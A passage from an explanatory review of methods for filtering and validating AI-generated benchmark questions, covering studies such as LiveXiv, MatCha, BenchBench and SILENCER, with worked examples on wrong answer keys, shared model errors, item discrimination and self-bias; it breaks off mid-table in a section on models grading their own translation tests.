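Li and colleagues released VeriSciQA as training data rather than as a benchmark, so they also tested the filters by training a model on the items, as they had done with ArXivQA. They used 20,272 items from each of three points in the pipeline. Before training, the model averaged 55.9% on the four outside measures. Training on unfiltered items lowered this average by 0.37 percentage points, while items that had passed the text checks raised it by 0.24 points and fully checked items raised it by 2.05.

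The first improvement, from −0.37 to +0.24, is very small. One of the four measures has only 122 questions, so a single answer there moves the average by 0.2 points, and three answers could account for the whole improvement. The effect of the image check is more convincing. Training on the fully checked items raised the model's score by 2.1 points on 1,000 reasoning questions about charts, while training on SPIQA lowered it by 2.7.

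Even so, the gain from training on a set of questions is a poor measure of how good they are as test questions. Raters preferred SPIQA to ArXivQA on all four qualities, but training on SPIQA lowered the average score by 0.37 points, while training on ArXivQA raised it. The gain evidently depends on a set's subjects and question types as well as its error rate.

### When the generator and verifier see the same image

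Shabtay, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) built *LiveXiv*, a benchmark drawn from recent arXiv papers, and planned to extend it every month without human review. The first version has 7,328 questions on figures and 9,000 on tables, from 250 papers. GPT-4o writes a detailed description of each figure with the help of its caption, then uses the figure and description to write questions and answers. For each table, it gets an image and the contents as text.

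The blind test asks Llama-3.1-70B, a text-only model from Meta, each question more than once. It removes only the questions that the model consistently answers correctly, about 30% of the total. This rule is less likely than VeriSciQA's to remove a good question because of a lucky guess, although a model that always favors the same plausible option can still guess correctly every time.

Claude Sonnet then receives the image, the question and GPT-4o's answer, and either agrees or disagrees with the answer. Both models interpret the same image and may misread it in the same way.

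For example, both models might misread the dose-response plot and choose B as the more potent compound, and the wrong key would enter the benchmark. In VeriSciQA, the key would come from the paper, whose authors know that A is more potent. If o4-mini misread the plot and chose B, its answer would not match the key, so the filter would discard a sound item but would not add a wrong key.

Li and colleagues give this as the main reason for separating the text from the figure. The argument is good, but their training test compares different amounts of filtering, not the two designs. The designs also differ in that LiveXiv shows its verifier the proposed answer while VeriSciQA does not, and a model may accept an answer that it would never have chosen by itself.

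The "performance deviation" of less than 2.5% in LiveXiv's abstract is a difference in model scores, not the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Shabtay and colleagues verified 1,000 items by hand, half on figures and half on tables, and compared 17 models' scores on these with their scores on the full set. The average absolute difference was 2.3 points for figures and 2.1 for tables.

These differences provide very little evidence about the keys. Drawing 500 items at random would shift a score of 47% by about 1.8 points on average, and a sizable share of wrong keys may not shift it much more. For example, if a model scores 47% on sound items and matches the key on 25% of faulty ones, its overall score when a tenth of the items are faulty is 44.8%, only 2.2 points lower.

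A preliminary hand check of the agreement step is more informative. It found that Claude's review reduced the proportion of wrong answer keys by 38.5% and removed 6.15% of the valid items. If 10% of the keys were wrong beforehand, between 6% and 7% would still be wrong, depending on whether 38.5% is the drop in the share of items with wrong keys or the fraction of wrong keys caught. The actual starting rate is missing, so the final rate is unknown.

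Shabtay and colleagues considered adding more verifiers, but warn that requiring more models to agree could exclude difficult questions. They also warn that the filter may favor Claude, which checked the questions GPT-4o wrote. Claude scored 75.4% on figures and 83.5% on tables, while the next-best model scored 66.6% and 62.1%. The ranking of models did not change when Claude wrote the questions and GPT-4o checked them.

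The choice of verifier still matters. A later version of LiveXiv added the weaker Qwen2-VL-72B as both generator and verifier. The gap between scores on the hand-checked questions and scores on the full set grew, but stayed below five points on average. Shabtay and colleagues think Qwen's mistakes added noise.

### Filters based on difficulty

Some benchmark builders use a model's answers to remove questions that are too easy. Lai, Zheng and colleagues (*Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?*, 2025) did this for MatCha, a benchmark on the images materials scientists use to study the structure of samples. They collected 2,165 figures from 340 articles in Nature journals, split them into panels, and matched each panel with its part of the caption and the relevant text. GPT-4o then wrote 26,891 multiple-choice questions, including the wrong answer choices.

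Three small open models (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision) attempted each item three times. The filter removed an item only if all nine answers were correct. Two doctoral candidates in materials science then reviewed the remaining items. They kept an item only if its image was a real photograph or a plot of real data, a specialist could answer the question from the image alone, and answering required more than simply reading printed text. Of the items generated, 994 (3.7%) passed both steps. Lai and colleagues added 506 items made from existing sets of labeled microscope images, for a total of 1,500.

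A question that is answered correctly every time is probably easy. The questions that remain after removing these include both hard ones and ones with wrong answer keys, which is why MatCha needed expert review.

*AIBench*, by Liao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), does the opposite and automatically discards questions that models get wrong. It tests whether image generators can draw a correct diagram of a method described in a paper. A model answers questions about the drawing, and wrong answers count against the image generator, so the questions must be sound.

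Gemini 3 Flash turns the paper's description into a graph of components and connections. It then uses the graph and the authors' own diagram to write the questions. The screen has two steps:

1. Gemini 3 Flash answers the questions from the original diagram. If it gets too many wrong for a paper, the pipeline drops that paper and all its questions.
2. For each remaining question that it got wrong, Gemini 3.1 Pro tries again with the method text as well. If that answer is also wrong, the pipeline drops the question.

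The second attempt saves questions that were merely too hard for the smaller model, but it may also save questions that only the text can answer. Those questions would be faulty in a test of figure reading, but AIBench is meant to check whether a drawing contains what the text describes, so they may be legitimate there.

In the first step, Gemini 3 Flash checks questions it wrote itself, so it could repeat its own misreading of the diagram. Human experts therefore reviewed every surviving question. They also made simple questions harder and added new difficult ones, presumably because filtering for questions that models can answer leaves too many easy ones. The finished benchmark has 5,704 questions on 300 papers.

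### How a filter changes the share of wrong keys

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, 100 of which have wrong answer keys. Suppose also that a model's answers match the key on 80% of the questions with correct keys and 20% of those with wrong keys.

| Rule | Sound items left | Faulty items left | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Drop items where the model matches the key | 180 | 80 | 31% |
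| Keep only items where the model matches the key | 720 | 20 | 2.7% |
| The same, but the model matches 60% of wrong keys | 720 | 60 | 7.7% |

Dropping the matched items makes the test harder but triples the share of wrong answer keys, the same kind of side effect as in RefineBot's loop. Keeping only the matched items produces a much cleaner set but discards 180 sound items that were hard for the model. The benchmark then contains few questions that its verifier can't already answer, so it will soon be too easy for stronger models.

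The effect depends on two rates. Let a be the share of sound items on which the model matches the key, and b the share of faulty ones. The odds are the number of faulty items divided by the number of sound ones, here 100/900 or 1/9. Then

odds after keeping matches = odds before × b/a

odds after dropping matches = odds before × (1 − b)/(1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the first rule divides the odds by four and the second multiplies them by four.

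Stronger models make the second rule worse. If a rises to 0.95 while b stays at 0.2, dropping the matched items leaves 45 sound items and 80 faulty ones, so 64% of the set is faulty. A filter that worked tolerably with an older model can therefore leave a mostly faulty set with a newer one, even though the generator makes no more mistakes.

MatCha removes an item only if all nine answers to it are correct, so it discards far fewer sound items than a rule that requires only one correct answer. If each answer were independent and had an 80% chance of being right on a sound item, all nine would be right only 13% of the time. The filter would remove about 120 of the 900 sound items and practically none of the faulty ones, raising the faulty share from 10% to 11.4%. But a model that answers correctly once will usually do so again, and different models tend to find the same items easy. The true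 effect is therefore larger, though still smaller than under the one-answer rule.

Retesting unmatched items, as AIBench does, also reduces the number of sound items lost. Suppose a second model answers the 260 unmatched items and again matches 80% of the sound ones and 20% of the faulty ones. This restores 144 of the 180 sound items, but also 16 of the 80 faulty ones. The set now has 864 sound items and 36 faulty ones, so 4% of it is faulty. That may be an acceptable trade-off, because the hard items are the most useful for telling strong models apart. The rates are optimistic, however, since items that one model gets wrong are likely to be difficult for the next.

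### How often models share a mistake

The value of b is the hardest to measure, because this requires items that people have already identified as faulty. LiveXiv's preliminary check gives a rough estimate. Claude accepted about 94% of the valid items. It also accepted about 61.5% of the invalid ones, if the 38.5% means the share of wrong keys that it caught. These rates are close to the last row of the table. Claude may have accepted invalid items because it shared GPT-4o's misreadings, or because it readily accepts an answer it is shown.

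Text-only questions provide better evidence on shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors. Models from the same company also shared more, but only by about two percentage points after accounting for accuracy, so choosing a verifier from another company is a limited safeguard.

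That 60% covers only items that both models get wrong, whereas b covers all items with wrong keys. If the verifier errs on half of the items with wrong keys and chooses the generator's wrong option in 60% of those cases, b is 0.3, and keeping the matched items would leave a faulty share of 4%. At the same 60% rate, b would reach 0.6 only if the verifier erred on every item that the generator got wrong.

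Adding more verifiers may not help much. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote lost many of those correct answers because the other models agreed on a wrong one.

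However, when nearly all models agree on an answer that differs from the key, the key is suspect. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes seven such questions from *MMLU-Pro*, a harder, ten-option successor to MMLU. On each, at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option, which the key marked as wrong. Six of the seven had a wrong key or more than one correct option. Such cases were rare, and most of the questions that every model failed had a single, correct key. Deleting every question that models fail would therefore remove some obvious mistakes, but also many good questions.

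A better use of the verifier's answers is to choose which items an expert reads. In the example with 1,000 items, the verifier's answer differs from the key on 260. An expert who reads only those, about a quarter of the total, can remove the 80 faulty ones and keep the 180 that are hard but sound. This leaves 900 sound items and 20 faulty ones, so 2.2% of the final set is faulty. If the verifier shares the generator's errors and matches 60% of the wrong keys, the expert reads only 220 items and misses 60 faulty ones, or 6.3% of the final set. The expert should therefore also read a random sample of the items on which the verifier agrees with the key.

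## Measuring difficulty and discrimination with a panel of models

An expert can judge whether an item is sound, but can't easily predict how many models will fail it (its difficulty) or whether stronger models will do better on it (its discrimination). Benchmark builders measure both by having a panel of models answer every item. *BenchBench*, by Zheng and colleagues, does this for questions that several language models wrote to the same specification, so it compares the generators as well as the items.

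### How BenchBench works

The seeds are topic summaries, which Zheng and colleagues call domain cards. They extracted the cards from four human-made benchmarks: CSBench (computer science), WeMath (mathematics), MedXpertQA (medicine) and ToMBench (reasoning about what people believe and want). Each card lists a subject's main topics, typical terms and a few example questions. Some subjects appear in both English and Chinese, or with and without instructions about images, for a total of nine variants.

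Each generator wrote about 300 questions per variant. Quotas set how many should cover each topic, use each format and reach each of five difficulty levels. About a quarter had to be "adversarial", meaning designed to provoke a particular kind of mistake. After every batch, a program counted how many questions were still missing and requested more. The cards contain no source text that settles an answer, so the generator had to supply the answer key from its own knowledge.

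Six models wrote questions for every variant, and ten answered them. For computer science in English, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast also wrote and answered questions. Programs scored 78% of the answers to the retained questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the rest, which were mostly free text.

A filter then removed items that broke the required format or could not be scored reliably. It also removed items that a judge model, given the answer key and a few of the panel's answers, labeled ambiguous, badly posed or wrongly keyed. The filter kept 14,893 of the 16,669 items (89%).

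### Which generators wrote better questions

| Generator | Items removed as broken | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Panel's mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 3.5% | 0.301 | 7.0% | 82.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.9% | 0.241 | 7.8% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.8% | 0.213 | 9.5% | 81.2% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 12.6% | 0.209 | 8.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.205 | 9.8% | 83.6% |
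| Qwen3-Next-80B | 14.1% | 0.189 | 12.3% | 80.8% |

Generators with more broken items tended to have lower discrimination, with a correlation of −0.62. The discrimination figures cover only the retained items, so the broken ones can't have lowered them directly. Zheng and colleagues think ambiguity and unstable answer keys add noise, which makes strong and weak models harder to tell apart. If so, a generator with many detected faults probably also has undetected ones in the retained items.

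That is plausible, but the correlation is based on only six generators. A 95% interval for it runs from about −0.95 to +0.38, and without GPT-5-mini it shrinks to −0.15. Among the three variants with their own published tables, the correlation is −0.56 for computer science in Chinese and −0.54 for the medical image condition, but +0.04 for computer science in English, the only variant with eight generators.

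The ranking of the generators also changes with the subject. Qwen3-Next has the lowest discrimination overall but the highest (0.434) for computer science in Chinese. Llama 4 Maverick lost 6.4% of its computer-science questions in English and 23.9% in Chinese. Testing several generators on the intended subject and language is therefore better than choosing the one with the best average.

Zheng and colleagues also asked whether models that answer well write good questions. They scored each generator with an index that rewards discrimination and penalizes broken items and negative discrimination. The rank correlation between this index and answering skill was 0.37, and they conclude that writing benchmarks is a separate ability from answering them. But about a quarter of random orderings of six models would give a correlation at least that high, so the result is compatible with either no relationship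 or a strong one.

### Whether the rankings of models stay the same

People mostly use benchmarks to rank models, so it matters whether different sets of questions give the same ranking. *Kendall's tau* measures this by comparing every pair of models:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Ten models make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.6 would mean that 36 pairs kept their order and nine switched.

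For each variant, Zheng and colleagues calculated tau between the model ranking on each generator's questions and a reference ranking, taken either from the human-made seed benchmark or from the combined results on generated questions. Agreement varied sharply. In some variants, the rankings were stable whichever model had written the questions, while in others they were much more sensitive to ambiguity and weak discrimination. Agreement with the combined results shows that different generators' questions produce similar rankings, but those rankings could all differ in the same way from the ranking on human-written questions.

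Chance will also produce some reversals. The panel answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, and one generator's set for one variant has about 270 retained questions, so each model's score has a standard error of roughly two percentage points. Models that score within a few points of each other could easily rank in the opposite order on another set of equally good questions.

### Model families

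For computer science in English, Zheng and colleagues compared each model family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on the other families' questions. A family that does better on its own questions may have an unfair advantage, or it may have written easier ones. As a rough check, the last column uses their published averages to show how much better the whole panel did on that family's questions than on the other families' questions.

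| Family | Own questions | Other questions | Family's gap (points) | Panel's gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 93.6% | 91.0% | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Gemini | 88.8% | 87.0% | +1.8 | +2.7 |
| Doubao | 88.8% | 87.3% | +1.5 | +1.3 |
| Llama | 83.3% | 82.3% | +1.0 | +2.2 |
| DeepSeek | 91.5% | 90.8% | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Grok | 92.7% | 92.6% | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 89.5% | −3.1 | −4.2 |
| Claude | 79.0% | 88.1% | −9.1 | −3.0 |

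The two gaps differ by at most about 1.2 points for every family except Claude. Qwen, for example, did worse on its own questions because they were harder for everyone. Claude's questions were also harder than average, but that explains only about a third of its deficit, and the rest is unexplained. Across all the variants, Zheng and colleagues describe family effects as measurable but typically modest.

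### The medical image condition

MedXpertQA includes a set of exam questions with medical images. Zheng and colleagues ran the generators on this set twice, first for text-only questions and then with "visual priming", in which the instructions told the generator how to refer to images. Visual priming gave these results:

| Generator | Items removed as broken | Mean discrimination | Items with negative discrimination | Panel's mean accuracy | Items kept |
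|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 2.1% | 0.235 | 7.1% | 88.7% | 275 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.7% | 0.225 | 8.3% | 84.1% | 253 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 13.7% | 0.222 | 6.8% | 81.9% | 253 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.0% | 0.220 | 7.0% | 86.6% | 284 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 10.3% | 0.128 | 12.7% | 85.9% | 269 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash | 19.6% | 0.105 | 11.3% | 76.6% | 221 |

The panel was less accurate than in the text-only condition on every generator's questions, and the share of items removed rose from 8.6% to 11.7%. Zheng and colleagues suggest that visual grounding can reduce saturation and change what the questions measure.

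The answering models almost certainly saw no images. In the published template, each question has a field for whether it uses a visual and another for a written "visual instruction", but none for an image. The prompts for the answering models have slots only for the stem and the options. The paper lists its released files as cards, questions, answers, scores, tables and code, with no images. Three of the ten answering models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama 3.3 70B) accept only text.

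The answering prompt also leaves out the visual instruction. The panel had no picture, and it had a description only if the stem repeated one. Without that description, a question asking which abnormality a chest X-ray shows would be unanswerable. A question that mentions that the X-ray shows a collapsed lung and asks for the treatment is an ordinary text question.

The panel averaged about 84% in this condition, which was in effect a blind test, so most of the questions evidently needed no image. Adding the missing X-rays and scans would not fix these questions, because a model could still answer from the text. The drop in accuracy may come partly from the few questions that did need an image, and does not show that the medicine was harder. The study by Zheng and colleagues is therefore informative about generated text questions, but its difficulty and discrimination figures do not apply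 to questions with real images.

### What the human audit can show

Zheng and colleagues' two raters read 25 items from each of the six main generators and completed the ratings for 146. At least one rater found a fatal flaw in 3.4% of these (95% interval 1.5% to 7.8%). The interval is only a guide, because Zheng and colleagues deliberately drew items from several quality levels rather than at random from the whole set.

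The raters agreed on few of the fatal flaws and agreed even less on the five-point scales. Alpha was 0.02 for whether the key was correct, −0.22 for format, −0.43 for whether the item was solvable, and lower still for ambiguity. Zheng and colleagues sensibly treat these ratings as qualitative and use only the fatal flaws for numerical comparisons.

Even those comparisons are very uncertain. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-Next each had two fatal flaws in 25 items, Gemini 2.5 Flash had one in 24, and the other three generators had none. Finding none in 25 is compatible with a true rate of up to 13%, and finding two in 25 is compatible with a rate from 2% to 25%. The rank correlation between fatal flaws and the automatic broken rate was 0.46, with an interval from −0.57 to 1.00. The audit makes it unlikely that a fifth of the items have fatal flaws that readers would notice, but it can't confirm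 that the automatic measures identify the better generators. That would take several hundred items per generator and raters who agree on what a fatal flaw is.

### Whether a model's difficulty label means anything

Zheng and colleagues' generators labeled the difficulty of every question from L1 (easy recall) to L5 (very hard, multi-step reasoning). The filter for broken questions removed 4% at L1, 6% at L2, 11% at L3, 16% at L4 and 20% at L5. It also removed 19% of adversarial questions but only 8% of standard ones. Question format may explain part of this, since free-text and multi-answer questions failed more often than ordinary multiple choice. Still, builders who ask for harder questions should expect more faulty ones.

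A faulty question can easily be mistaken for a hard one. On Qwen3-Next's questions for the Chinese version of ToMBench, the stronger panel models scored 62.1 points lower on adversarial items than on standard ones. Zheng and colleagues present this as effective adversarial design, and they may be right. But Qwen3-Next's questions also had the highest broken rate and the most negative discrimination overall, so someone should check the answer keys for those items before concluding that the design worked.

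*QuantumBench* (Minami, Ishigaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's difficulty ratings with those of experts on 769 quantum science questions from university course materials. Three researchers rated each question from 1 (the answer is immediate) to 5 (the solution is hard to identify), skipping topics outside their expertise, and the median became the label. GPT-5-chat-latest then rated the same questions by the same criteria.

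The experts put most questions at level 2 or 3. GPT-5-chat-latest spread its ratings almost evenly over levels 2, 3 and 4, so it rated the questions as harder overall. Minami and colleagues suspect that it could not distinguish the middle levels and that long problem statements full of equations led it to give higher ratings. People wrote the questions in this study. A model might rate the difficulty of its own questions more accurately, though nothing in the study suggests that it would.

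Expert ratings are also an imperfect standard. Models did worse on questions with higher ratings, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between levels 2 and 3. Their average accuracy was only 29% on one level 2 question, about whether two quantities fully specify a quantum state.

Real test results are a more direct check. In *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, An and Wang (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite write 378 multiple-choice questions for data-science lectures, with one third labeled easy, one third medium and one third hard. They used 311 of these in class and collected 7,888 responses from 54 students, who did not see the labels.

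The rank correlation between the difficulty label and actual difficulty was 0.06. The models had also assigned each question a level in Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of thinking skills that runs from recall to more complex tasks. That level agreed closely with the difficulty label (0.90) but not with actual difficulty (0.02). Questions labeled harder had longer stems, longer options and more numbers, but questions with longer options were slightly easier for the students (correlation −0.18).

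About 70% of the questions had no wrong answers from students, which limits how well any difficulty label could correlate with the results. But that alone can't explain a correlation of 0.06. If every question that somebody missed had been labeled hard, the correlation would have been close to 0.8. The test does hide differences among the easy questions, because about 25 students answered each one, too few to separate a question that 97% of students would get right from one that 99% would. These labels were useless for choosing questions for this class, though a more demanding test might reveal a weak relationship between the labels and difficulty.

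Other studies of difficulty estimates have had mixed results. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), models estimated what percentage of students would solve school mathematics problems, and their estimates correlated with the real percentages at between −0.14 and +0.14. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reported better results on a large reading and writing test, where GPT-4.1 reached a weighted kappa of 0.578. This version of kappa penalizes large misses more than small ones. The newer GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty, perhaps because the questions were easy for it. A stronger generator therefore won't necessarily label difficulty better, and measuring difficulty is safer than asking a model to estimate it.

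### When generated and human-written questions disagree

A set of generated questions can be reliable for one comparison and unreliable for another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) showed this with text-only systems that search a document collection and use a language model to answer from the passages they find. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions and answers for each of four collections, two based on Wikipedia and two from the software company Pega. The study compared these with 94 to 100 human questions per collection.

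The first experiment compared four systems with the same answering model but different search settings. Three retrieved one, five and ten passages, and the fourth retrieved ten with no minimum relevance. The systems ranked mostly the same on generated questions as on human ones. Tau averaged 0.84 when the team scored answers with BLEU, a measure of word overlap, and 0.67 with both another overlap measure and a measure of similar meaning. Four systems make six pairs, so a tau of 0.67 corresponds to five pairs in the same order and one reversed. However, tau averaged only 0.08 on a measure of whether the most useful passages came first. One passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not a human one.

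The second experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five answering models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time the rankings often disagreed. Tau was low for several combinations of document collection and scoring method. It was sometimes negative, meaning that more pairs of models switched order than kept it.

The human and generated questions differed. The answer to one human question, "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", depends on the year. A generated question from the same collection asks which award a certain actor won at a certain film festival. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that simple, specific questions like this leave less room for models to differ, and that GPT-4o may have benefited from its own style. The search settings were easier to rank because retrieving more passages usually helped on both kinds of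 question.

With only four or five systems per ranking, the team did not test for statistical significance. They also used a simple prompt and no filtering, so a more careful pipeline might do better. Some of the disagreement may come from scoring free text against a reference answer, which multiple choice avoids. But the rankings also disagreed on the two measures that did not use the reference answer. Generated questions are therefore worth checking against at least a small set of human questions before they are used to rank models.

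### Too few test-takers

Schools can try out a question on thousands of students, whereas Zheng and colleagues had ten models for most variants. A discrimination estimate from ten test-takers is very noisy. If an item's true discrimination is 0.25, about one panel of ten in four will give it a negative value by chance. Between 7% and 12% of each generator's items had negative values, and chance alone could account for that many. It takes about 60 models to distinguish a true value of 0.25 from zero with reasonable confidence. (These figures use a normal approximation, which is rough for right-or-wrong answers.)

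Averaging over hundreds of items makes a generator's mean discrimination steadier, but the same ten models answer every item, so a peculiarity of the panel affects every average. Running each model more often does not solve this. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated runs reduce the noise in one model's results but do not add independent test-takers.

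Panel data become much more useful with more models. Truong and colleagues used results from HELM, a public leaderboard, to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, partly by looking for low or negative correlations. Experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. On GSM8K, many invalid questions appeared near the top of the ranked list, but fewer appeared further down, and no single method caught them all. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) sorts models into six groups by overall score and plots each group's accuracy on a single item. Accuracy should rise from the weakest group to the strongest. A panel of ten would average fewer than two models per group.

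### Shared mistakes

The ten models in BenchBench are also less varied than ten unrelated models would be, because they come from six companies, four of which supplied two each. In a study of correlated errors, Kim and colleagues found two Llama models that chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong, apparently because one was built from the other. Adding closely related models to a panel provides little extra information.

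Shared mistakes can even give an item with a wrong answer key high discrimination. Suppose a generator misreads the dose-response plot and marks B as the more potent compound. If the five strongest models on the panel make the same mistake and the five weakest mostly guess something else, the strongest models match the key more often, so the item's discrimination is high. This can happen even when the generator is unrelated to the panel models, because accurate models tend to share errors.

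Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found less shared structure than Kim and colleagues' results might suggest. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern in which questions they got right together, apart from overall skill, came from preferences for certain answer letters. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a small excess remained when that model was excluded. The two findings are compatible, since many models can choose the same tempting option without having the same gaps in knowledge. But a few weak models that tend to choose "A" can distort the item statistics. Ali removed the effect of letter preferences on guesses by rotating the options and counting a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation.

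### Items that everyone passes

Average accuracy on Zheng and colleagues' sets is above 80%, so the sets probably contain many questions that every model answered correctly. Discrimination is undefined for these questions. If every model answers 150 of 270 questions correctly, the other 120 determine the whole ranking. Leaving the 150 out of the mean discrimination would also make the set look better than it is, because the mean would describe only the questions that some model missed. A report should therefore state how many questions every model answered correctly and how many every model missed, along with the averages.

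These counts depend on the panel as much as on the questions. The panel's models all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones would probably pass even more of the questions.

Right-or-wrong scoring also hides differences. Two models may both choose the correct option, one giving it a probability of 51% and the other 99%. Takayama and Shimizu use these probabilities in a standard model of test results:

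expected result = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.702 × a × (ability − b)))

Here b is the item's difficulty, with higher values for harder items, and a is its discrimination. The expected result can be either the chance of a right answer or the probability a model assigns to the correct option, so one calculation can include both right-or-wrong results and probabilities. In simulations, adding models with known probabilities improved the item estimates more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong results.

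The probabilities a model gives to the answer options are not always available, because some companies do not release them and some models reason at length before choosing an option. The method also assumes that these probabilities and the model's rate of correct answers measure the same ability, which may not be true if the two come from different prompts.

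## Testing whether the model that wrote the questions has an advantage

Benchmark builders often test a model on questions it wrote. Its score may then be too high because the questions cover topics it handles well, use phrasing familiar to it, or have errors in the answer key that it repeats when it takes the test. Researchers call this advantage *self-bias*.

### Measuring self-bias

A high score on one's own questions proves little, since the questions may be easy for everyone. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, therefore compare each model with a set of reference models that take the same test:

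relative score = model's accuracy / average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own questions − relative score on questions written by people

Take three invented models that each write a test, answer every test and serve as the reference models:

| Author of the test | A's accuracy | B's accuracy | C's accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% |
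| A | 91% | 70% | 49% | 70% |
| B | 92% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| C | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |

A's self-bias is 91/70 − 60/50, or +0.10. B's is 84/80 − 50/50, or +0.05, and C's is 30/40 − 40/50, or −0.05. B scores 34 points higher on its own test than on the human test, but nearly all of that difference comes from B's questions being easy. On a test where the reference models average 70%, a self-bias of 0.10 equals seven percentage points.

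The result depends on the human test being a fair baseline. Suppose C had seen that test in training and scored 55% on it. The average would rise to 55%, C's self-bias would fall to −0.25 and A's would rise to +0.21, even though the generated tests were unchanged. Yuan and colleagues encountered this problem. Some of their models had negative values on most generated tests, and a statistical check found signs of contamination in two of seven models on mathematics and four of seven on language understanding.

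However, contamination can't produce a positive average self-bias. In the example, the average is +0.03 before and after C's score changes, because relative scores on each test average exactly 1 when the models under study are also the reference models.

Differences in difficulty between tests can make models appear to have an advantage on their own questions. Dividing each model's score by the average score on that test corrects for how high the scores are, but not for how far apart they are. Suppose a strong and a weak model score 60% and 40% on hard questions, and 90% and 80% on easy ones. If the strong model writes the hard test and the weak model writes the easy one, their relative scores on their own tests are 1.20 and 0.94. These average 1.07, which gives an average self-bias of +0.07 even though neither model has an advantage on its own questions.

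### What Silencer found

Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write and answer text-only tests. Their baselines were two human-made benchmarks, MATH for mathematics and MMLU-Pro for language understanding. Self-bias averaged 0.103 on mathematics and 0.058 on language understanding.

They then tried to isolate three sources:

| Source | How they isolated it | Mathematics | Language understanding |
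|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | The model writes the keys for human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of topics | The model writes the questions, and o3-mini rewords them and writes the keys | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Style | The model rewords human-written questions, and the human keys stay | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The three values add up to more than the total, so the sources evidently overlap. Wrong answer keys are clearly the largest source. The tests for wrong keys and style start from the same human-written questions for every model, so the difficulty problem is much less likely to affect them than the overall averages.

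The effect of wrong keys is easy to estimate. If a share e of the keys is wrong, the generator repeats its own mistake with probability s, and another model makes the same mistake with probability o, then

generator's advantage = e × (s − o)

On mathematics questions, o3-mini judged about 12% of the generated answer keys wrong. At that error rate, if the model that wrote the questions matches 80% of the wrong keys and other models match 30%, it gains a six-point advantage over them. If only 2% of the keys were wrong, the advantage would be one point.

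### How much the remedy removes

Silencer, the method the paper is named after, first changes the individual questions. The generators pool their lists of topics and other question attributes, and each writes questions from a merged list. A randomly chosen generator rewords each question. All the generators also answer it, and the generator that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning before setting the answer key again.

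The method then combines the tests from different generators, giving more weight to generators whose tests produce scores close to the combined results. It recalculates the weights until they stabilize.

| Version | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Merged topic lists only | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording only | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
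| Revised keys only | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, tests combined equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, tests combined by weight | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

The starting values differ from the earlier averages because these experiments drew generators and reference models at random from a larger pool.

Changing individual questions removed only 15–36% of the self-bias. Revising the answer keys helped less than the size of the wrong-key effect would suggest, probably because few keys improved. The keys' accuracy on mathematics rose from 87.7% to 89.2%.

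Combining the tests accounted for most of the reduction in self-bias, largely through dilution. Each question may still favor the model that wrote it, but when three models contribute equally, each has written only a third of the questions, so a self-bias of 0.100 should fall to about 0.033. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. The combined test also agreed better with the human one. On mathematics, the correlation between models' scores on the two tests rose from 0.79 to 0.94. The whole procedure used about 30% more tokens.

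### When the same model also grades the answers

Multiple-choice tests need no grader, but many generated benchmarks ask for free text. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied translation, where one model can both write the source texts and grade the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts in Aymara, Bemba, Kurdish and Luo. All three models translated every text into English, and the model that had written the text graded the translations. The researchers converted the grades to ranks, with 1 as the best:

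| Translator | Average rank on Gemini's test | On GPT-4.1's test | On Claude's test |
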